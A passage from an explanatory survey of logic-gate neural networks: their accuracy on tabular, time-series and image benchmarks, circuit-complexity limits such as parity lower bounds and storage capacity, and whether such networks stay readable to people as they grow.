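A separate program first reduces each time series to summary statistics. The time-series networks in the table receive only the 40 most useful ones, so a rule is only as clear as the statistics it uses. Yue and Jha also report a higher score, 0.811, from training ten networks per dataset and keeping the one with the best test result. The average over all ten, 0.787, is the fairer figure because it doesn't use the test answers to choose a network. Two specialised methods, MiniRocket and MultiRocket, scored 0.835 and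 0.851, but they turn each sequence into roughly 10,000 to 50,000 features.

### Images

Wright's networks from 2023 reached 93.9% on Iris, a small table of flower measurements, but only 94.0% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The digit network underfitted, meaning that it did not even fit its training images well. Logic-gate networks have since done much better on MNIST. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, compared three designs on it and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

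| Dataset | Network | Accuracy (%) | Gates trained | Gates after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DiffLogicNet, medium | 98.80 | 384,000 | 214,000 |
| MNIST | TreeLogicNet, large | 99.33 | 11.8 million | 6.2 million |
| MNIST | Compact network, small | 99.31 | 260,000 | 130,000 |
| MNIST | Compact network, medium | 99.38 | 520,000 | 251,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffLogicNet, large | 62.57 | 1.28 million | 780,000 |
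| CIFAR-10 | TreeLogicNet, medium | 71.37 | 7.0 million | 3.66 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Compact network, tiny | 62.71 | 145,000 | 85,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | Compact network, large | 72.56 | 2.33 million | 1.08 million |

DiffLogicNet is the original logic-gate network of Petersen and colleagues, with random wiring. TreeLogicNet, from the same group, is convolutional, meaning that it applies each small circuit, called a kernel, at every position in the image. Each kernel is a tree of gates, and a tree with d levels has 2ᵈ − 1 gates. In the compact networks, each kernel is a single gate, and training chooses which two signals in a 3 × 3 patch it reads. Simplification typically eliminates about half of the gates by removing constants, copies and gates that don't affect the output, and by merging negations into neighbouring gates.

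A person reading a convolutional network needs to understand each kernel only once, but this saves less work than one might hope. In the medium compact network for MNIST, about 200,000 of the 520,000 trained gates are copies of 2,560 kernels. The other 320,000 are in two ordinary layers at the end, where every gate is separate. The last layer has 160,000 outputs, 16,000 for each digit, and the network picks the digit whose outputs include the most 1s. Nobody could follow all this by hand, and even the 8,000-gate networks of Mommen and colleagues and of Fojcik and colleagues, which reach 98.45% accuracy, are too large to read.

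The loss of accuracy is clear on CIFAR-10, where ordinary image networks exceed 95%. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, binarised networks score between 80% and 86%, but they need roughly 1,000 times as many logic operations as the large compact network. Yue and Jha quote 86.29% for a convolutional logic-gate network from Petersen's group. Wang and colleagues exclude that group's larger models because they contain layers that compute with real numbers, so this figure doesn't show how accurate gates alone can be.

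The gap probably grows as the images become more varied. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best compact network had 6.75 million gates and classified 23.5% of images correctly. In *From MNIST to ImageNet*, Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and varied the number of classes up to 1,000. Their logic-gate network had six layers of 256,000 gates each, about 1.5 million in total. With up to 100 classes, it came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network with three layers of 512 neurons, but it fell behind with more classes. That ordinary network was small, and a modern image model would have been much more accurate.

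### Language

The language systems built so far are small or specialised. The Transformer Program that Friedman and colleagues trained to mark names in news text beat an ordinary transformer, but it handled only short sentences and didn't generate text. Brändle and colleagues mention a recurrent logic-gate network for translation that performs comparably to a GRU, a kind of recurrent network that predates the transformer. This result is weak evidence of how such a network would compare with current language models, and it gives no reason to think a person could read the network.

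### Three reasons for losing accuracy

A network may lose accuracy because no network of its size can represent the right function, because training fails to find a good network even though one exists, or because turning the inputs into bits discards information. The time-series results contain a likely example of each.

On the ChlorineConcentration dataset, the logic-gate network scored 0.646, while a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, scored 0.776 with the same 40 statistics. The statistics contained more information than the network used, so the network or its training was at fault. On Haptics, every model averaged below 0.47, which suggests that the statistics left out important information or that the task is hard. On Earthquakes, the network averaged 0.643 over ten runs, but the best run reached 0.718. Networks of this type can therefore do better than they usually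 do, although with only 139 test examples, part of the difference may be luck.

### Functions that don't fit

The balance-scale dataset in the table above follows the simple rule that the scale tips towards the side where weight times distance is larger. Weight and distance each take five values on each side, which makes 625 possible cases. Perreault and colleagues point out that their network can represent the rule only by trivially encoding all of them. It used 94 rules and still scored only 57.5. This limitation comes from the choice of operations, because two product neurons and a comparison would be enough to represent the rule.

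The shrunken ImageNet photographs present a different problem, which may be that each output depends on too little of the image. After six layers of two-input gates, an output can depend on at most 64 of the image's 9,216 bits, or 0.7%, while every first-layer neuron in the ordinary network receives all of them. Brändle and colleagues gave both networks the same bits, so lost information doesn't explain the gap between them. Doubling the width to 512,000 gates per layer didn't help much, which is consistent with this explanation because a wider network doesn't let each output depend on more bits. Adding layers would, but it also makes training harder.

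### Good networks that training misses

One setting in the experiments of Brändle and colleagues isolates the effect of training almost perfectly. During training, the network divides the vote for each class by a number τ before converting the votes into probabilities. A small τ makes the network confident on the basis of a few votes, and a large one makes it cautious. After training, τ has no effect, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which is largest. With 67 classes of handwritten characters and clothing, the accuracy was:

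| τ | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 56.8 | 75.4 | 83.4 | 78.4 | 62.1 | 83.5 |

The logic-gate networks in these five tests had the same layers and the same kinds of gates. A poor choice of τ would have made them look 27 points worse than an ordinary network, even though they can match it. The best τ also depends on the task. With only two classes, τ = 100 was the best of the five values.

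Wang and colleagues also improved accuracy without adding gates. During training, each neuron holds 16 candidates, each with an operation and two inputs, and outputs a weighted mixture of them. Once one candidate has at least 95% of the weight, the program keeps it and replaces the other 15 with random new ones. If no candidate stands out, it replaces all 16. On CIFAR-10, a network with 48,000 gates scored 56.1% with this method and 52.8% with fixed random wiring. A network with 512,000 gates and learned wiring slightly outperformed one with 1.28 million gates and random wiring. Hardening the layers one by one during training instead of all at the end raised the accuracy of the two smallest convolutional networks by about two points.

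Gradual hardening had a similar effect in the regression networks. Their training slowly lowers a temperature, which makes every soft choice sharper. On a dataset about Parkinson's disease, R² was 0.690 without this schedule and 0.798 with it. Trying 128 combinations of settings instead of 32 raised it to 0.859, though some of those settings also change the network's size. XGBoost still did much better, at 0.975. Yue and Jha suspect that a single logic-gate network may have limited capacity, but because training alone made such a large difference, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap is due to capacity.

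Monk's second problem is a clearer test because the exact answer is known: an "exactly two of six" rule, which takes 15 clauses. The network of Perreault and colleagues could hold 128 clauses but found only about half of the correct ones, and its F1 score was 79.2. Since it had enough room, either training failed or the 432 examples, some of which were set aside for testing, were too few to determine each clause.

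Distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one that has already learned the task, offers another test. It changes what the smaller network learns from but not which functions it can represent. If this improves accuracy, the smaller network could already represent a more accurate function than the one it learned without distillation.

### Detail lost in the inputs

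A network of gates needs its inputs as bits. For photographs, the usual method compares the brightness of each colour in each pixel with several thresholds. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, brightnesses of 0.51, 0.6 and 0.74 all become 1, 1, 0, so the differences between them are lost. More thresholds preserve more detail but leave more inputs to choose from. Wang and colleagues used three thresholds for their smallest CIFAR-10 networks and 31 for the largest.

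Rounding pixels to black or white barely reduces accuracy on handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues rounded every MNIST pixel this way and still reached 99.38%. Rounding can therefore account for very little of the error in Wright's 94.0% result, and most of that error must have come from the network or its training.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' networks scored 69.5% when each gate in the convolutional layers could read only one channel (one of the layer's parallel maps of the image), but 64.9% when it could combine them all. One would expect a gate with more choices to do at least as well. Their explanation is that thresholds damage the colour information, leaving some channels nearly empty and others as partial outlines, so combining them mostly adds interference. To check this, they repeated the test on MNIST, which has no colours, and the restriction made almost no difference.

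The check is weaker than it looks because the MNIST networks were already above 99% accuracy, which left little room for a difference to appear. The result may also reflect a failure of training to find good pairs of inputs, since there are many more pairs to search when a gate can choose among all channels.

In tables, the way a program cuts numbers into bits matters less. Yue and Jha's classification networks normally learn their own cut-offs. Fixing the cut-offs in advance, using the splits of a decision tree, lowered average accuracy from 77.9% to 77.1%, but raised accuracy on the Letter dataset from 69.1% to 71.5%. For time series, the choice of statistics had a larger effect. Going from a standard set of 22 to the selected 40 raised the logic-gate network's average from 0.731 to 0.787, and the other classifiers improved by similar amounts.

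### When the restriction helps

A restriction can also improve accuracy by ruling out wrong answers. In the noisy XOR task, the right answer is the XOR of two inputs, but the data also contain irrelevant inputs and many false labels. Wright's network scored 97.9%, higher than an ordinary neural network but lower than a Tsetlin machine. A network of logical operations can express the true rule very briefly, and it has less freedom than a flexible model to use the irrelevant inputs to fit the false labels.

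On the stroke data in Yue and Jha's table, the logic-gate network beat the ordinary one by 14 points. A random forest did almost as well as the logic-gate network, while two other methods scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. The 14-point advantage may come from differences in how the training programs treated the rare class rather than from the network itself, because balanced accuracy depends heavily on that treatment when one class is much rarer than the other.

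Brändle and colleagues tested a clearer case, using up to 2,000 invented classes of 784-bit inputs. Each class fixes between 5 and 40 of the bits and leaves the rest random, so a single AND can describe it. The ordinary network's accuracy dropped to around 50% with 1,000 or more classes, and the larger logic-gate network was still more accurate than it with 2,000. But the logic-gate network decided by counting votes, and its gates, about 1.5 million of them, were far too many for anyone to find the ANDs by reading them.

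## Which functions become expensive or impossible to express?

A network of ANDs and ORs did badly on the balance scale task because those operations can express its rule only by listing the cases. Limits of this kind don't depend on training, so many of them can be determined exactly using mathematics.

### One neuron with five inputs

Five yes/no inputs have 32 combinations, and a function can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2³² functions, or about 4.3 billion. A single AND neuron with 0/1 weights can compute 32 of them, one for each set of included inputs. If negated inputs are also available, each input can be included as it is, included in negated form or left out, which gives 3⁵ = 243 functions.

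| One neuron with five inputs | Functions it can compute |
|---|---|
| AND | 32 |
| "At least k of these inputs" | 82 |
| AND, with negated inputs available | 243 |
| "At least k of these inputs", with negated inputs available | 812 |
| Threshold neuron with real weights | 94,572 |
| All functions | 4,294,967,296 |

A neuron with real weights can compute more functions because one input can count for more than another. With three inputs, threshold neurons can compute 104 functions, while votes that allow negated inputs can compute 56. The other 48 are the festival neuron's two mixed rules, x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) and x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), with inputs swapped or negated. A network of named operations needs two neurons for each of these. Mathematicians have counted the threshold functions exactly only up to nine inputs, and the OEIS, an encyclopedia of number sequences, labels its entry *Number of threshold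 functions of n or fewer variables* "hard".

Even a threshold neuron can compute only about one in 45,000 functions of five inputs. With two inputs, it can compute all of the 16 functions except XOR and its negation. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) gives a short proof for XOR. Suppose a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ computes XOR. It outputs 1 when only x₁ is 1, so w₁ ≥ θ, and likewise w₂ ≥ θ. It outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, so θ > 0. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ > θ, so the neuron outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, where XOR outputs 0.

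A lookup-table neuron with five binary inputs can compute all 4.3 billion functions of those inputs, though hardly any of them have names. Training the original logic-gate design would require a separate number for each function, while the truth-table version from Rüttgers and colleagues needs only 32.

### AND and OR without NOT

Changing an input from 0 to 1 can raise the output of an AND or OR neuron but never lower it. Functions with this property are called monotone. A network of monotone neurons is monotone too, because a rise in one layer can cause only rises in the next. Majority neurons with 0/1 weights are also monotone, so adding them doesn't let the network express non-monotone functions.

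Of the 4.3 billion functions of five inputs, 7,581 are monotone. ANDs and ORs can express all of these, using one AND for each minimal set of inputs that makes the output 1. But no network of ANDs, ORs and majorities can compute NOT x or XOR, however large it is. Such a network can't express a rule like "prescribe penicillin if there is an infection and no allergy" unless the designer supplies "no allergy" as an input.

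With negation, networks can express every Boolean function, because every truth table has a DNF. But most functions need very large networks, whatever the operations. At most 2^B networks can be written down in B bits, so they express at most 2^B functions. There are 2^(2³⁰) functions of 30 inputs, so nearly all of them need a description of about a billion bits. The choice of operations only determines which few functions have short formulas.

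### Parity and the value of depth

The parity of ten bits, which is their XOR, takes nine XOR neurons but 512 clauses as a DNF. *Separating Circuits*, a 2021 text on such limits, includes the proof that no DNF can use fewer. A clause that left out an input would stay true when that input flipped, even though the parity would change. Each clause must therefore include all ten inputs, which makes it true for only one combination. Of the 1,024 combinations, 512 have an odd number of 1s, and each needs its own clause.

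One more layer makes a large difference. Split the ten bits into blocks of three, three, two and two:

1. In the first layer, 24 OR neurons provide the pieces for writing each block's parity, and its negation, as an AND of ORs.
2. In the second layer, eight AND neurons each stand for one pattern of block parities with an odd number of 1s.
3. A final OR neuron joins the eight patterns.

That makes 33 neurons instead of 513. For 100 bits in ten blocks of ten, the same plan takes 10,753 neurons, while the DNF has about 6 × 10²⁹ clauses. In general, splitting into blocks lets a network with d layers compute the parity of n bits with roughly 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) neurons.

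In the 1980s, Hastad, in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, proved that networks of ANDs, ORs and NOTs can't do much better. *Separating Circuits* (2021) states the bound with an explicit constant. A network with d layers needs at least

2^(n^(1/(d−1)) / 10)

neurons. The proof fixes most of the inputs at random values. An AND of small ORs then very probably becomes simple enough to rewrite as an OR of small ANDs. This puts two layers of ORs next to each other, and they merge into one, so the network loses a layer. Repeating the step leaves two layers with short clauses. But fixing some inputs of a parity leaves the parity of the others, or its negation, and a two-layer network for that needs clauses that mention every remaining input. A network that was too small at the start therefore can't have computed parity.

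*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked version of this proof. The proof implies that, for any fixed number of layers, the size of a parity network eventually outgrows every polynomial in n. The explicit bound is weak for small n, however. With three layers and 100 inputs, it requires only two neurons, while the construction uses 10,753. With three layers and a million inputs, it requires more than 10³⁰.

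*Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) reports that nobody has proved a stronger bound for any specific function in forty years. The paper presents a construction, found by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, for every function whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1. With n inputs and d layers, the construction needs 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) neurons for some constant c, about as many as parity needs. For majority, adding a third layer reduces the exponent from roughly n to a multiple of √n. The network may still be very large, whereas a single majority neuron can compute the same function.

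### Changing the operations moves the cost

Parity takes few neurons to compute if the neurons can count. *Constant Depth Threshold Circuits For Exhaustive Epistasis Detection* (2026) uses a classic method with two layers of threshold neurons. For ten bits, five neurons check whether at least 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 inputs are 1, with every weight equal to 1. If seven inputs are 1, three of these neurons output 1, and 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so the parity is odd. The subtraction requires a weight of 2. With 0/1 weights and negation, 16 neurons are enough: ten that count, five ANDs of the form "at least 3 and not at least 4", and an OR. This version is easy to follow because it checks whether exactly 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 inputs are 1.

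Graded signals can make the network smaller still. Ghoukasian and Kratsios show that a ReLU network can compute the XOR of ten inputs in eight layers with at most two neurons in each, although no single neuron computes an XOR. The network adds up the inputs, then shrinks the total in steps that don't change whether it is odd. It subtracts a total above 8 from 16, then a result above 4 from 8, a result above 2 from 4, and a result above 1 from 2. A total of 10 becomes 6, then 2, stays at 2 and ends at 0, so the parity is even.

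The number of connections also depends on the activation. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks with smooth S-shaped activations and at least three layers can compute parity with a number of connections proportional to the number of inputs, while threshold networks of any fixed depth need more. But this advantage seems to require very large weights, because the paper also proves a lower bound matching the one for threshold networks when the weights grow no faster than a polynomial.

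A single XOR neuron can compute parity, but a network made only of XOR neurons can compute few other functions. An XOR of XORs is another XOR, since any input that appears twice cancels out, so extra layers add nothing. Even with negation, such a network can compute only 64 functions of five inputs, and AND is not one of them.

Pavlov (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, takes parities as the basic terms and combines them with a vote. Inputs are −1 or +1, so the parity of a group is, up to a minus sign, the product of its members. With two inputs, a and b, the terms are 1, a, b and ab. Each term gets a weight of −1, 0 or +1, and the output is the sign of the sum. If +1 means true, then:

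- XOR is the sign of −ab.
- AND is the sign of a + b − 1.
- The majority of three inputs is the sign of a + b + c.

Every function can also be written exactly as a sum of these terms with real coefficients, without taking the sign. In this form parity is short and AND is long, the reverse of DNF. The parity of ten inputs is a single term, while the AND of ten inputs, a single clause in DNF, needs all 1,024. A shorter sum is often enough if only its sign has to match the function. For the AND of a and b, the term ab can then be dropped.

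Pavlov's networks learned all 16 functions of two inputs by gradient descent. He also found exact solutions for the ten three-input and ten four-input functions he tested, but he tried every combination of weights for three inputs and combined calculation with random search for four. Between 36% and 39% of the weights were zero, so a typical function of four inputs used about ten of the 16 terms. Each term has a precise meaning, but a vote among ten parities is much harder to follow than a few clauses. With 16 inputs there are 65,536 possible terms, and a program has to estimate their coefficients from samples. Building in the fact that majority depends only on the number of 1s raised accuracy on that function from 72% to 86%.

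### How much can one neuron memorise?

Physicists measure a neuron's flexibility by its storage capacity. They generate random input patterns, give each a random label of 0 or 1, and ask how many patterns the best possible weights can label correctly. The storage capacity is this number divided by the number of weights, for a neuron with very many inputs.

*Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) explains that the capacity for real weights is two patterns per weight, which follows from a counting theorem Cover published in 1965. Without an adjustable threshold, a neuron with three weights can produce 2 × (1 + 5 + 10) = 32 of the 64 possible labellings of six patterns, or half. With 12 patterns, it can produce only 134 of 4,096. This share drops from nearly all to nearly none around two patterns per weight, and the drop is sharper for neurons with more inputs.

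Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2016), in *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision*, collect the corresponding figures for restricted weights:

| Weights | Inputs | Patterns per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Any real number | −1 or +1 | 2 |
| Real, but not negative | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 | 0.833 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.59 |

0/1 weights are fairly compared with non-negative real weights, which have the same kind of input. Restricting those weights to 0 and 1 lowers capacity, the number of patterns stored per weight, by 41%. Allowing a few intermediate values recovers most of the loss. A formula fitted by Baldassi and colleagues gives about 0.87 patterns per weight for whole-number weights from 0 to 5, but a reader would then have to compare weights again.

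No neuron with two-valued weights can store more than one random pattern per weight. N such weights have 2^N settings, and each pattern rules out about half of those remaining, so on average only one setting is left after N patterns. The real limit is lower, because a few unusual sets of N patterns leave a great many settings and raise the average, while a typical set leaves none. *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (2007) describes an algorithm that finds suitable weights for more than 0.7 patterns per weight, so much of this capacity is usable in practice.

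Krauth and Mézard predicted the capacity for −1/+1 weights in 1989 with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. Ding and Sun later proved that a neuron can store this much, and Huang proved in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) that it can't store more, but both proofs depended on numerical conditions that nobody had fully verified. In *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026), Shmalo verified them with a computer-assisted proof, which establishes a capacity of 0.8330786. The proof doesn't cover 0/1 weights, and the figure of 0.59 for those still comes from the non-rigorous method.

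Restricting a neuron to AND reduces the number of patterns it can store far more than restricting its weights to 0/1 does. Unlike the neurons above, which add up their inputs, an AND neuron can include only inputs that are 1 in every pattern labelled 1. Each such pattern rules out about half of the remaining inputs, so out of 1,000 inputs, about eight remain after seven patterns and one after ten. The neuron therefore fails after roughly 15 random patterns, half of them labelled 1, while a vote with 0/1 weights over the same inputs could store about 590.

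Random labels contain no rule, though, so nobody needs a readable network to store them.

### Many ANDs on shared neurons

Ordinary networks don't need a separate neuron for each operation. They can compute in superposition, with each neuron contributing to many results.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) analyses a layer that must provide the AND of every pair of m inputs. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs require 499,500 neurons. If only a few inputs are 1 at a time, the number can instead grow like m^(2/3), which is 100 for 1,000 inputs, though the actual number also depends on constants and logarithmic factors. Each neuron in this smaller layer checks whether at least two inputs in a random subset are 1. To find x₁ AND x₂, the next layer averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

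Suppose each subset contains any given input with probability 10%. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, every neuron in the average outputs 1. If x₁ and x₇ are 1 instead, only the neurons whose subsets also contain x₇ output 1. These are about a tenth of the neurons, so the average is about 0.1 when it should be 0. The error grows as more inputs are 1 at once, so the method needs sparse inputs.

These neurons technically satisfy both restrictions, because their weights are 0 or 1 and "at least two" is an ordinary operation. A vote with 0/1 weights could also replace the average. The resulting formula would be exact, but "at least two of these 100 unrelated inputs" means nothing to a reader. Restricting the neurons to AND prevents this kind of sharing. An AND neuron with four inputs outputs 1 only when all four are 1, so it can't detect two separate pairs.

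Ordinary networks can share neurons among features, but Adler and Shavit (2024) proved limits on the gain in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Computing m′ features, such as the ANDs of m′ chosen pairs, takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Representing m′ features without computing them can take far fewer neurons, as few as log m′.

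A rough count explains these numbers. Specifying which pairs to combine takes about log m′ bits per pair, and the weights must store this information. Since n neurons have about n² weights between one layer and the next, n² must be at least about m′ log m′. Computing the AND of *every* pair requires no choice of pairs, so a network can do it with fewer neurons than this count would suggest.

For a million chosen pairs, leaving constants aside, the bound is about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters. A network with one AND per neuron needs a million neurons, but each has only two weights of 1, so there are two million connections. With a million inputs, recording the source of each connection takes about 20 bits, or about 40 million bits for the whole list. Superposition saves many neurons but doesn't obviously save information. Having fewer neurons helps hardware that stores every weight,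 including the zeros, much more than it helps someone reading a list of formulas.

Small networks do learn to share neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained networks with one hidden layer to compute logical formulas and found codes in the signs of their weights. In these codes, the inputs to an AND have matching weights on the same small group of neurons. In their hand-built illustration, x₃ and x₆ both have a weight of 1 on neurons 4 and 10, which each compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1).

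Suppose neuron 10 also belongs to the code for x₂ AND x₄. If x₂ and x₃ are 1, neuron 10 incorrectly outputs 1, but neuron 4 outputs 0. The next layer can avoid the error by requiring a high total from both neurons. With enough neurons per code and little overlap between codes, most such errors are harmless.

These codes appeared in the trained weights much more often than chance would produce, and they emerged gradually during training. As the formulas grew longer, the codes no longer fit in the available neurons, and accuracy broke down. The networks did not seem to have another method. For several small networks, Adler and colleagues could recover the complete computation from the weights alone, so sharing neurons doesn't always make a network unreadable, though someone has to decode it first. Most of their results, however, concern networks with a single hidden layer whose tasks were already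 logical formulas.

### Curves become staircases

When cut-offs turn a continuous input, such as temperature, into bits, the network's output can't change between one cut-off and the next.

Leblanc and Germain use this to derive a lower bound on the error of networks with step activations. The first layer divides the inputs into regions. Later layers can merge these regions but can't split them, so all inputs in a region get the same prediction. The best such prediction is the average of the right answers in that region. Whatever the later layers do, the mean squared error on the training data is therefore at least the variance of the right answers within the regions, averaged over the examples.

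Take the curve y = x² for x between 0 and 1, with cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75:

| x | Right answers | Best constant output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.06 to 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.56 to 1 | 0.77 |

With four steps, the mean squared error is 0.0069 if all values of x are equally likely, or a typical error of about 0.08. Moving x from 0.499 to 0.501 makes the output jump from 0.15 to 0.40, although the curve hardly changes. With k equal steps, the typical error is about 1/(3k), so making it ten times smaller takes 40 steps instead of four. If the function depends jointly on ten inputs, dividing each into four ranges gives over a million regions.

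The number of neurons needed to compute x² again depends on the vocabulary. A product neuron that receives x twice, with both weights at 1, computes it exactly. Logic gates can also manage with fewer neurons if they receive x as binary digits rather than as comparisons with cut-offs. Eight digits distinguish 256 values, and long multiplication can square any of them exactly with 64 ANDs and 56 small adders of two neurons each. The output still changes in steps, but the number of steps doubles with each added digit, while the size of the circuit grows with the square of the number of digits.

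## Does the function stay readable as the network grows?

A circuit that squares eight-digit binary numbers has 176 neurons, but a person can follow it because most of it repeats one small adder. Training rarely produces such a repeated structure. In most trained networks, a reader has to work out the neurons one by one, so readability depends on how many neurons there are as well as how simple each one is.

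### From five gates to hundreds of thousands

Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, trained a logic-gate network that ended up with only five working gates. It runs in a cellular automaton like Rule 30, but on a grid instead of a row. Each cell holds eight bits, and at every step the network computes a cell's new bits from its old ones and its neighbours'. The cells start with random bits, and the goal is a 16 × 16 checkerboard after 20 steps.

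After training, 22 gates did something other than copy a signal, and 17 of these had no connection to the output. The remaining five draw the checkerboard, and they also work on a 64 × 64 grid. (A diagram of the circuit discussed online has six gates, but one is redundant.) Anyone can check five gates by hand, but they describe only one update of one cell. The pattern spreads from the bottom left of the grid to the top right, which is easier to discover by running the network than by reading it.

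The same researchers trained a network on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with a short rule. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The trained network gives the right answer for all 512 possible states of a cell and its neighbours. But its circuit has 336 gates, not counting those that only copy a signal. Some of these gates may have no effect on the output, as with the checkerboard.

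Neurons that count can express the rule much more briefly. A cell is alive at the next step if at least three of the nine cells (itself and its neighbours) are alive and fewer than four of the neighbours are.

| Form of the Game of Life rule | Size |
|---|---|
| Neurons with 0/1 weights that count or combine | 3 neurons |
| Shortest possible DNF | 84 clauses of eight conditions each |
| Circuit found by training | 336 gates |

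All three compute the same function, but only the first looks like the rule a person would give. Miotti and colleagues suggest that circuit size follows task complexity, since a grid of coloured stripes took 465 gates and the outline of a lizard took 577. But the networks for these tasks also had more memory per cell than the checkerboard network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task complexity. The Game of Life also shows that a short rule can become a long circuit.

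Image classifiers are much larger. The smallest logic-gate network that Wang and colleagues list with above 99% accuracy on handwritten digits still has 130,000 gates after simplification.

### Does size cancel the advantage?

The checkerboard started an argument on an online forum. The person who posted it was excited that, given enough time, somebody could understand everything about how such a network works. With an ordinary network, researchers might work out an outline, but they could never be sure that nothing else was happening in the parts it left out.

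One participant replied that logic-gate networks are too large to be substantially more interpretable than ordinary ones. Both have millions of nodes, so researchers have to look for larger units of meaning in either case. The original poster agreed that finding such units, such as a part that detects trees, is essential, and that tracing causes is pretty much useless without it. But the poster thought it much better to have both, and said that sparse, crisply defined connections make causes easier to trace.

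A single output stays readable. Because each gate has only two inputs, an output after six layers depends on at most 63 gates and 64 inputs, and a patient reader can trace why it is 1. A neuron that reads the whole previous layer has no such limit. But the digit classifiers decide by comparing votes from thousands of these outputs, so each trace explains only one vote, and explaining the whole decision takes too many steps for a reader to follow.

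Participants also proposed two ways to make the networks easier to read, but offered no results for either. Training could favour groups of gates that the network uses repeatedly, like the one-bit adders in a larger adder, or a language model could write explanations of the circuits.

### What the labels do

Readability depends on labels as well as size. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that models built from logic or probability look readable largely because somebody has labelled their parts. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. If the labels are replaced with random strings, the mathematics stays the same, but a reader can no longer learn much from the diagram. The same diagram could describe how the season affects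 room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

Wentworth thinks interpretability is about connecting the parts of a model to things in the world, which a label alone doesn't do. Someone can write "tree" next to a variable, but checking that the variable reliably stands for trees is as hard as it is for a neuron in an ordinary network. He even suggests that unlabelled neurons have an advantage, because nobody is misled into thinking they understand them.

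The argument applies to named operations because a name like "AND" specifies how a neuron combines its inputs, but not what its output stands for. Wright's coat rule, "cold OR very warm", is obviously odd because it calls for a coat on very warm days. Written as "x₂ OR x₄", the rule is just as easy to restate and follow by hand, but nobody would notice the problem.

However, readers of a network with named inputs don't have to guess what its hidden neurons stand for, as they do with Wentworth's diagram. They can derive each neuron's meaning, such as "cold AND NOT warm", from the inputs. Only the inputs need trustworthy labels, and the people who collected the data can usually vouch for those.

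The replies to Wentworth's post were mostly about model size. One commenter wrote that a model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a deep network that needs 5,000. But if the first needs a trillion and the second a quadrillion, the commenter argued, both are hopeless to interpret and the difference hardly matters. The commenter thought Wentworth's point was true and important but his title was too strong, and suggested saying instead that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

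Another participant named large symbolic models that people manage to work with, including the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software. No single person may understand all of such a program, but it is still far more interpretable than a trained network. These examples also support Wentworth's argument, because people wrote those programs piece by piece and labelled the pieces as they went, while training a network with a million gates produces no labels.

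### "Warm" and pixel 117

Readers can easily understand an input such as "warm", or a short combination of such inputs. A pixel is also clear on its own, since it shows whether one spot in an image is white, but people don't think about digits in terms of single spots. Moving a handwritten 3 slightly to the left changes many of the network's inputs, even though a person still sees the same 3.

A complete description of a network can do little to help people understand it. Shi, Shih and colleagues mapped the effect of every pixel on the network they had compiled into an exact diagram, the one for which three white pixels guarantee the answer 0. For most pixels, switching from black to white could push the answer in only one direction. Many pixels near the right and bottom edges had no effect because none of the network's filters reached them. A block nearer the middle had no effect either,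 because the only filter that read those pixels had no influence on the output. These findings are exact, but they don't amount to an idea of what a 0 looks like. The researchers conclude that the network had learned which pixels best separated its training images, not the conceptual difference between the two digits.

A designer could add another network that turns pixels into named inputs, such as "contains a closed loop". The formula built on these inputs might then be short and sensible. But the reader would have to trust that the input really detects closed loops, which is the problem Wentworth describes.

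### How people cope with rules, tables and trees

Few papers that call a model readable have tested whether people can read it. Two experiments in which people used simple logical models suggest what makes such models harder to read.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared four ways of presenting a classifier: decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions test weighted sums of several features. Participants used them to solve problems, and the researchers recorded how accurate, fast and confident their answers were. Participants did significantly better with decision tables on all three measures and also voted them the easiest to use.

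In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), inexperienced participants became slower, less accurate and less confident as the models grew. They also found it considerably harder to answer logical questions about a model, such as whether it confirms a given statement, than to classify a new case. Readability in the strict sense depends more on the logical questions, since restating a whole function requires more than applying it once.

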